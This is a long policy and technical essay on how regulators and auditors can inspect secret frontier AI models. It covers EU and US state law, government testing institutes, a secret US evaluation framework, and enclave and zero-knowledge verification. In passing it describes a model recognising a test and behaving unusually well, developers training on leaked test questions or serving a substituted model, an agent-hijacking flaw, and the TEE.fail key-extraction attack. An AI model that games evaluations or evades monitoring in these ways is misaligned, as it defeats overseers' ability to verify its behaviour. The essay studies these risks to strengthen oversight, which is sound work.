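The AI Act has its strictest rules on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, then supervises the model in up to three stages:

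1. The AI Office asks for documents. The developer must already have a file on the model's design, training methods, data, computing power and test results. The AI Office can also ask for anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying.
2. If the documents are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also order a test to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel.
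3. Where necessary, the Commission can order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

To test a model, the Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets one program send requests to another, so on its own it gives only black-box access. The article does not mention weights, though "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to include them. A developer could dispute that reading in court.

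A developer that refuses access or gives a misleading answer risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's other rules on these models. For a company with €20 billion in annual sales, the maximum is €600 million.

But these articles do not let officials enter a developer's offices or question its staff under oath, as American bank examiners can, so the AI Office has to know what to ask for. JPMorgan's examiners missed the significance of the new risk model even though they worked inside the bank. An official who depends on written requests will find it even harder to notice something odd.

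The developers' duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission's powers to demand documents, test models and fine developers began only on 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it will use them. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

### The Code of Practice

Much of the practical detail is in a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the Act.

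A developer that signs the safety chapter gives the AI Office its general framework for managing risks, and a report on each model by the time the model goes on the EU market. The developer may black out only what national security law requires. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer can remove sensitive commercial information.

The arrangement resembles a drug master file, but favours the regulator in two ways. The AI Office gets the model report automatically, whereas a drug regulator may not read a master file until a customer's application relies on it. The Code also expects qualified outside evaluators to test the model, unless it is as safe as one already assessed or the company has looked for an evaluator and not found one. Where appropriate, evaluators should get a version with as few safeguards as possible, though the company still chooses who does the testing.

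### Does Article 78 favour secrecy?

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Officials may request only data that is "strictly necessary", must store it securely, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

Kilic's complaint that the law overprotects companies' secrets could apply to this article. It protects ordinary confidential business information as well as trade secrets, and has no general test that weighs the public's interest in a document against the company's. It also gives researchers and journalists no right to see anything.

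The text gives little support to this criticism as it applies to inspectors' own access. Article 78 mostly governs what officials do with information once they have it, and the articles on documents and tests contain no exception for trade secrets, so a developer can't cite the material's value as a reason to refuse a valid request. Article 78 also leaves officials free to exchange information with other authorities and issue warnings. It refers to the exceptions in the EU's 2016 trade-secrets directive, which protect journalism and people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

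The words "strictly necessary" are more troubling, because an official who does not yet know what is wrong with a model will struggle to show that a particular document meets that test. A developer's lawyers can use this to delay or narrow a request. The duty to delete data is a smaller problem. It could prevent a later inspector from comparing the model in use with the one the AI Office tested, but the AI Office could solve this by keeping a hash of what it deletes.

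The criticism is strongest on public access. The AI Act does not require the AI Office to publish model reports the way the European Medicines Agency publishes clinical reports. Outsiders can still request documents under the EU's general access law, which lets an overriding public interest prevail over commercial interests. But the EU's courts have often let the Commission presume that its investigation files are confidential, and the Commission may well claim the same presumption for its AI files.

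### SB 53 and the states that followed

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

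California receives two kinds of reports that the public cannot obtain under the state's public-records law. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

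The summaries give officials some information about models that no customer has seen. But the company writes them, and the law gives the office no right to examine the model or the full assessment. A careless developer might have skipped the assessment that would have revealed a problem.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections may be among the more useful parts of the law, since it was an insider who exposed Ranbaxy's false records. Federal trade-secret law also gives immunity to someone who discloses a secret to an official in confidence solely to report a suspected violation.

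Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) wrote *Trust but Verify*, a report on carrying out SB 53, for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. According to the report, officials may adopt bad rules if they act before they understand the risks, but they leave people exposed if they wait. The law therefore relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and on government bodies to verify what the companies claim.

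California has so far relied more on trusting AI companies than on checking them. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, and the attorney general can act only when there is reason to suspect a violation. Singer and colleagues defend the law as a first step meant to produce evidence for later ones, but they conclude that the state needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state also has to decide how detailed the companies' frameworks must be and which incident reports to look at first.

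The report's list of contributors also shows how small the field is. Since working on it, one writer has moved to the state office that receives the incident reports, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI.

Singer and colleagues count New York and Illinois among the states with similar frameworks. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on terms that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience reading confidential files.

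### Redactions that nobody checks

Under SB 53 a developer may redact, without government approval, whatever is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it has removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Hattingh warned of this in September 2025, when California's law was still a bill and New York, Michigan and Illinois were considering similar ones. He gives the example of a developer that invents a very efficient safety test, which any competitor could copy after learning the basic idea. The developer could black out the entire procedure and still comply fully with the law, but readers could not judge whether the test was any good.

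All the bills except California's let the attorney general ask for the unredacted document. None required anyone to ask, or specified what the attorney general could do after reading it. The Illinois and Michigan bills also required an annual audit by a "reputable third-party auditor". Hattingh doubted that an auditor chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle a disputed claim of secrecy.

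His second worry concerns later laws. Under *Monsanto*, whether the government owes a company compensation for publishing its secret depends largely on what the company reasonably expected. If states let AI companies keep every trade secret now, even one that bears on a catastrophic risk, the companies can later argue that they relied on this when they invested. The tobacco companies in *Philip Morris* had no explicit promise of secrecy, but on Hattingh's reading they won partly because American law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret.

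He proposes two amendments:

- A developer could not withhold a trade secret if the public needed it to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The law could still exempt particular items, such as model weights, and developers could still black out material for security reasons.
- The developer would send its redactions to the attorney general with a justification. If the attorney general objected, the developer could argue its case or suggest another way to disclose the point, and would then publish a revised version.

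Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let officials challenge a claim of secrecy, and members of the public can petition them to do so. Some states have similar rules for fracking chemicals.

SB 53 as enacted contains neither amendment, but it is a little stronger than Hattingh feared, because "necessary" is a standard that a court can apply. The attorney general could sue a developer over an unjustified redaction, and has a general power to issue subpoenas in an investigation. But the attorney general would need some reason to suspect that the redacted passage was not really a secret, without having read it.

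The second amendment seems more useful, although Hattingh considers the first more important. The European Medicines Agency already works in much this way, and there are so few large developers that the reading would not take many officials. The first amendment is easier to evade. Hattingh says it would burden developers little, since they could still choose what to put in the framework and how to word it. A developer that wanted to hide a test could therefore leave it out instead of blacking it out. The first amendment would still give companies notice that their safety secrets might become public, which would weaken any later claim for compensation.

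### What government testers receive

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a small federal body within NIST, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to each company's major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations, including some of models the public had still not seen, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

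Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, does similar work. Companies also give it access voluntarily, and at first they were slow to do so. Politico reported in April 2024 that several had not let the institute test their models before release, five months after they promised at a summit in Bletchley to cooperate.

By September 2025, both institutes were getting much more access, according to accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published that month. Anthropic gave them versions of its system with different levels of protection, including none. It also supplied internal documents and the scores from its classifiers, the separate programs that decide whether to block a request. OpenAI gave the British testers a "helpful-only" model, which had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests, along with the written reasoning of its safety monitor.

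With safeguards off, testers can find out what a model can do and how much each layer of protection prevents. CAISI used its extra access to find two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a model that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute also used its access to find weaknesses, and sent in more than a dozen reports.

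Neither company described handing over its model weights. In Casper and colleagues' terms, the testers had black-box access to several versions, with some grey-box and outside-the-box access. They had much more access than a customer gets, but less than a slot-machine maker gives a Nevada laboratory.

The institutes also have little time and no authority over a release. In their November 2024 joint report on one of Anthropic's models, they acknowledged that they had limited time and resources. If they find a serious danger, they can tell the company and the rest of the government, but the company decides whether to delay the release.

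Government testers need no agreement to test open-weight models, because the developers publish the weights. In 2025 CAISI tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and published a long report. It is harder to report on models from American companies that keep their weights private, because the next test depends on the company's goodwill.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was unusually good at hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to set up two things.

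One is a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. A model above a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

The other is a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered, and if so give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These partners are companies that the developer and the government choose together for early access. The order gives the government access before those companies, although some news reports describe the period as 30 days before public release. The access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity,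 insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing.

There is a good argument for keeping the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to pass a published emissions test. Publishing the tasks might also help hackers by showing which abilities officials fear most.

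Secrecy about the threshold is harder to justify. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute think tank, objects in Breaking Defense (2026) that only the decision to give access is voluntary, and that the NSA applies the label through a test that the developer "can't see or contest". The EPA also keeps some of its tests secret, but the emissions limit is public, and a carmaker can challenge a finding in court.

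### A framework that the public cannot read

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline. It did not publish the framework, even though the order classifies only the benchmark and the threshold. An official told Axios that the government would not share something with everyone just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

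The next day, officials went through the framework with a selected group of companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) names Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and says that some smaller companies attended. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen details. Both reports may be right if the draft changed. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) said that only participating companies were to receive the details.

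Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those abilities or risks. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, only some employees could use them, and detailed logs would record who did. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit nearly final models instead of early versions.

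These precautions are sensible and resemble those in North Carolina's rule for reading voting-machine code. The reports leave out whether the government receives the weights or only sends questions to a model on the company's servers, which is the detail that matters most to an auditor. A preference for nearly finished models would also mean that officials learn little about models that a developer uses internally for months beforehand.

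The objections came from across the political spectrum. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, wrote on X that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, as Forlini reports. Smaller developers complained that they had been left out (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026), and critics feared that the government was deciding who would get a head start. On 9 September, 28 organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that some parts of the framework might have to stay confidential, but wanted its standards, requirements and procedures made public. Otherwise, they argued, the largest companies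 could shape rules that their competitors had never read, and Congress would have to write AI laws without knowing what the government was already doing.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the offices it asked, replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, according to a court filing by Protect Democracy (2026). The group sued four federal bodies on 1 September (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). It also wants the names of the participating companies and the contracts with them, and asked for an injunction against withholding unclassified records, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*.

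The exemption for trade secrets might cover parts of the contracts, but it should give the government little basis for withholding the framework, which officials wrote. The companies' secrets are therefore no obvious reason to withhold the rules for protecting them. The FDA has published its rules on confidential drug files for decades.

Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. He adds that nobody outside the process knows which models it covers, or whether a company that joins may still share its models with foreign governments. Britain's institute depends on such sharing.

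The government has also become less open about its test results. In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about the pause on 30 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

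### How voluntary is the testing?

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public use. Anthropic returned them to the market only after weeks of negotiation and work on their security. Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. It released the model widely in July, after the administration reportedly gave its approval.

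*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues from these events that the framework is "voluntary in name only". The centre, a liberal think tank and strong critic of the president, worries that he could favour a company in which his family had invested, or give one political party early access to a model. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the executive branch a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

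The White House denies that it approves releases. An official told CNBC that participation is voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The same article reports that companies used to draw up their own lists of partners who get early access, but now need the government's agreement to those lists.

The two cases show that a developer has good reason to fear saying no, so the word "voluntary" is doubtful. They don't show what would happen to a company that refused to join the framework, because both predate it. A published licensing law would at least set out what the company had to do and allow it to appeal. At present, an unwritten threat serves the same purpose as the FDA's power to block imports, and neither the company nor the public can check whether officials use it consistently.

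In September the administration added a set of promises, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. It relies on stronger internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation, so if one of these companies turned an auditor away, the auditor could not use the commitment to demand access.

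## Checking a secret model with secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

The American government classifies its tests of AI hacking ability, and private evaluators also try to keep their questions from the companies they test, which could train their models on the questions, deliberately or by accident. But to test a secret model, an evaluator normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this the problem of mutual privacy, in which each side needs something that the other wants to hide.

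| | Wants to hide | Needs from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, design, training data and methods, details of the safeguards | Assurance that the evaluator keeps to agreed limits and protects what it sees |
| Evaluator | Questions and scoring method | Proof of which version it is testing, a version without safeguards, sometimes the model's internals or training data |

The developer can most easily check that an evaluator is keeping to the limits by watching the tests, but this reveals the questions, which the developer does not need.

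A developer can promise not to record the questions, but the evaluator cannot verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions.

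Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to the Volkswagen scandal and note that an AI developer could cheat more easily. The developer usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the servers, so it needs no software to recognise the test.

A developer that watches the evaluation may be able to help the evaluators. After one early audit, Anthropic said it could have helped them find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model, even if the evaluators sometimes rediscover what the company already knows. Their preference seems right for a test that decides whether a model is safe to release, but less obviously right for research into a model's faults.

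A neutral intermediary could see both secrets, much as Nevada's laboratories see a slot machine's code, but the developer would have to trust that intermediary with the weights. Three technical tools can replace part of that trust.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The weights | A published hash | The hash method |
| Secure enclave | Encrypted weights, encrypted questions and an agreed program | A result, and a signed statement of which program ran | The chip's manufacturer, the program and the hardware |
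| Zero-knowledge proof | The weights and a prompt | An answer, and a file that proves how the developer calculated it | The mathematics and the checking program |

### Commitments to weights

To commit to a model, the developer publishes a hash of its weights, which exposes any later change without revealing the weights.

For large models, developers can use a tree of hashes. They cut the file into pieces, hash each piece, and then hash the results in pairs until one hash remains, which they publish. Later they can reveal a single piece along with the few hashes that connect it to the published hash. For a file of about a million pieces, 20 hashes are enough.

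A commitment fixes what the developer has promised to use, but it does not show what is running on the servers. To be useful, it has to cover hidden instructions and filters as well as the weights, because the same weights can behave quite differently with new instructions or a weaker filter.

Brundage and colleagues want an audit's findings to lapse automatically once the main assumptions behind them no longer hold. A changed hash is a simple trigger for this, but a crude one, because it doesn't distinguish a trivial update from a complete replacement.

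### Secure enclaves

Even a machine's operator cannot look into its secure enclave, but Trask and colleagues describe how an outsider can find out what is running inside:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip. The chip uses it to create a signing key, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory.
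3. As the software loads, the chip and then each layer of software hash the next layer before starting it.
4. The outsider sends a fresh number. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains this number and the hashes. As with the seeds in slot-machine checks, the fresh number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.
5. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the program that should be running.

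The comparison is useful only if the outsider can build the program from its source code and get an identical file. Huawei's reviewers in Banbury could not do this for years.

Each side wants to read the program before trusting it with a secret, but when the program tests an AI model, the developer's code for running that model may also be secret. Trask and colleagues let the developer black out parts of the code, as long as software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. These are elementary steps, such as adding two tables of numbers, and none of them can send data out. The evaluator can hide its scoring method in the same way.

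### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof needs no special hardware. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights W. For a prompt x and an answer y, it then produces a file which proves that

y = F(W, x)

where F is the calculation the model performs. Anyone can check the file without seeing W.

Checking would be pointless if it took as much work as running the model, but there are shortcuts. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the developer has to multiply the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the developer reports 51 instead of 50. The checker picks two random numbers, say 3 and 7, and does three small multiplications:

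- The second matrix times (3, 7) gives (57, 77).
- The first matrix times (57, 77) gives (211, 479).
- The reported product times (3, 7) gives (211, 486).

The last two results would be equal if the report were true, but they differ, so it is false. For matrices with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the full multiplication takes 125 billion steps and this check takes 75 million. If the checker draws each of its numbers at random from two billion possibilities, the chance that a false product passes is at most one in two billion.

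This simple check doesn't keep the weights secret, because the checker sees the matrices. In a real system, the developer commits to all the intermediate numbers and then reveals only a few combinations of them. The developer must calculate the check's random numbers from a hash of its own commitment, so it can't choose convenient ones. It also mixes random values into whatever it reveals, so the checker learns nothing about the weights.

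### A test from start to finish

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure that combines commitments with enclaves. Suppose a regulator allows a model to give harmful answers to at most 20 of 1,000 dangerous requests. With invented figures, the procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. The developer publishes a hash of its weights, which begins "7c1e".
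2. The auditor and the regulator agree on the questions and the scoring program. The auditor publishes a hash of them, which begins "a94b".
3. A cloud company starts an enclave. The enclave creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the enclave can read. The chip signs a statement containing this key and the hash of the enclave's software.
4. The developer and the auditor each check the statement. If the software is not what they agreed on, they stop.
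5. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and scoring program.
6. The enclave decrypts and hashes both, runs the test and counts 12 harmful answers.
7. It releases only the score and a signed statement: model 7c1e, test a94b, 12 out of 1,000. Then it shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.
8. Six months later, the regulator sends a question and a fresh number to the developer's public service, which also runs in an enclave. The signed reply includes the fresh number and the hash of the weights that produced the answer. The hash begins "7c1e" and matches in full, so the model that answered is the one that passed.

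| Party | Learns | Does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The score and the hash of the test | The questions |
| Auditor | The score and the hash of the weights | The weights or the individual answers |
| Regulator | The questions, the score and whether the deployed model matches | The weights |
| Cloud company | That an enclave ran, and for how long | The weights or the questions |

A hostile auditor could write a scoring program that reports a piece of the weights instead of a count. But a number between 0 and 1,000 carries only about 10 bits, and 70 billion weights take up about 1.1 trillion bits, so copying the model would take more than 100 billion runs. An enclave that released the full text of every answer would leak much faster. The developer therefore has to agree beforehand on which program may run and how much output it may release.

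The last step is the most demanding, because the developer must run its public service in enclaves, and not just the test.

### Trials with enclaves

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran a small trial in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. They tested GPT-2, an old model, on five entries from a biology dataset. The evaluator could see the model's design, according to Bucknall and colleagues. The software worked, but the developer had no secret to protect because GPT-2's weights were already public.

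In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a prototype of their procedure with a Llama model of 8 billion weights. Their enclaves had little memory and ran on ordinary processors without GPUs, the chips that usually run AI models, so the team compressed the model to 4 bits per weight.

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
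| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

A token is a word or part of a word. The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10 percent but doubled the cost because it needed a larger rented machine. Most of the remaining difference comes from the lack of a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues thought a version with suitable GPUs might cost about five times as much as ordinary use. The lower accuracy comes partly from the compression. A compressed model's score is good evidence about the full model only if the two behave alike.

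A trial with real secrets on both sides followed in 2026, which Google announced on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). OpenMined's software ran Google's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single Nvidia H100 GPU that supports enclaves. The questions came from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety test maintained by the industry group MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. They covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Staff of AVERI, the auditing research institute where Miles Brundage works, decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private questions.

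Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, are open about what the trial did not achieve:

- The code that runs Gemini uses some proprietary operations, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it or check it against an approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical file, because each build includes private signing keys.
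- Google's own services signed and verified the enclave's statement.

Google owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave, so an evaluator who suspected it of cheating would have had to trust it at several points. The trial is stronger evidence that two cooperating organisations can protect their secrets from accidental leaks than that an auditor could catch a dishonest developer.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5 percent, a figure from a 2023 Nvidia article. The main burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, but the largest models need many connected GPUs. Trask and colleagues propose testing one of those models in enclaves next.

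### What proofs of a model's answers cost

Until recently, proofs of this kind were practical only for small models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large took almost nine minutes on ordinary processors. Specialised systems are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports timings for one, zkLLM, on a Llama model with 7 billion weights. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, produced proofs for the answers of a model with 32 billion weights.

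The largest model with a published proof seems to be Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights. The proof was produced with FlashProve, a system that Anthropic and academic collaborators released on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way to detect a substituted model, and perhaps one day to verify that companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development. The FlashProve figures in this table come mainly from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

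| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights |
| Time to produce a proof | 388 seconds | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches |
| Size of the proof | 0.18 MB | 141 MB | 18.8 MB |
| Time to check it | 2.4 seconds | 19 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Work compared with running the model | Not given | 41 to 50 times | 72 to 94 times |
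| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

The machines differ, so the times are only roughly comparable. Maverick also uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token, which reduces the computation. Committing to its weights takes another 39 minutes, but one commitment is enough for about 16 million requests.

Larger models may not make proofs impossibly slow. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving facts about training, the proof took only 8.3 times as long for a model with 104 times as many weights. The largest model measured had 13 billion weights, and the timings included only the parts of the calculation that the system covers.

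The proofs also differ in how much of a model's reply they check. According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, a FlashProve proof by default checks only the most likely token to follow a text of 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including the random choices among possible next words. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model completely.

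A more basic limitation is that all three systems prove the answers of a whole-number imitation of the model. A proof needs an exact calculation, but AI companies run their models with rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the server handles at once. Solberg's imitation disagreed with the original on the most likely next token at 13.7 percent of positions in one test. FlashProve's disagreed at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions in two sets of text. To prove exactly what customers receive, a company would have to serve them the imitation.

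In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects that an honest company could then fail to prove a genuine answer from its normal service. His alternative checks randomly chosen pieces of the real calculation and allows for rounding. If a company falsified half the work, each sample would have a one in two chance of revealing it. After 105 samples, the chance of escaping detection would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁵, small enough to deter a company that secretly prepares an enormous number of proofs and submits only the luckiest.

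At Song's default setting, though, a company that falsified slightly less than half of the work could pass every time. Lowering this threshold to a tenth would require about 6.6 times the computing resources for the proof. His prototype took 450 seconds for a model of only 0.6 billion weights, and the argument that it hides the weights is still incomplete. For now, the objection is stronger than the proposed replacement.

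*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* goes further and checks only a sampled path through the model. Committing to a calculation takes 5.8 milliseconds, and verifying it takes 12. But each proof includes the weights along the sampled path, so a developer would reveal a small part of a secret model with every proof.

### Broken hardware, weak tests and other models

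An enclave's signature cannot be trusted if somebody has extracted the chip's signing key. Schnabl and colleagues list several known kinds of attack, including some that give the processor false information about where its data is stored. In October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated the TEE.fail attack, which lets someone with physical access to a server extract the key on which Intel's signatures depend, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. A developer that owns its data centres has such access, so an enclave there gives the auditor weaker protection against the developer than it gives the developer against outsiders.

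Running the test on several brands of chip would make a result harder to forge, as Schnabl and colleagues point out, but it would also give a thief more places to steal the secrets from. Song notes that some of the chips AI companies use, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, don't offer this kind of protection.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the hardware problem but depend on complicated software. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that FlashProve's method is sound. They also wrote a slow reference checker in Lean, which agreed with the fast checker on every test proof. But the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the code that runs all describe the same system, so a person still has to compare them.

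Enclaves and proofs do not make a bad test better. In the worked example, the signature guarantees that the scoring program counted 12 harmful answers, but the questions may have been too easy, or the model may have recognised them as a test and behaved unusually well. An auditor at the company could follow up a strange answer with a new experiment, but in an enclave both parties have to approve every new program. Trask and colleagues found that human approval was already the slowest part of the process. Enclaves are therefore better suited to repeating an agreed test on each new version of a model than to looking for unknown faults.

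A signed statement also covers only the model that was in the enclave, so a company could still run another for its customers. To prevent this, the regulator can demand proofs for ordinary customers' answers, chosen at random after the company has sent them. If another model had produced 1 percent of the answers, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Even if each proof took 94 times as much computing as an ordinary answer, 300 proofs would take only as much as about 28,000 answers, which is very little for a service with millions of users. But the company would have to keep records of its answers and run a version of the model that the proof system can handle. Sampling customers' answers also would not reveal a model that the company uses only internally.
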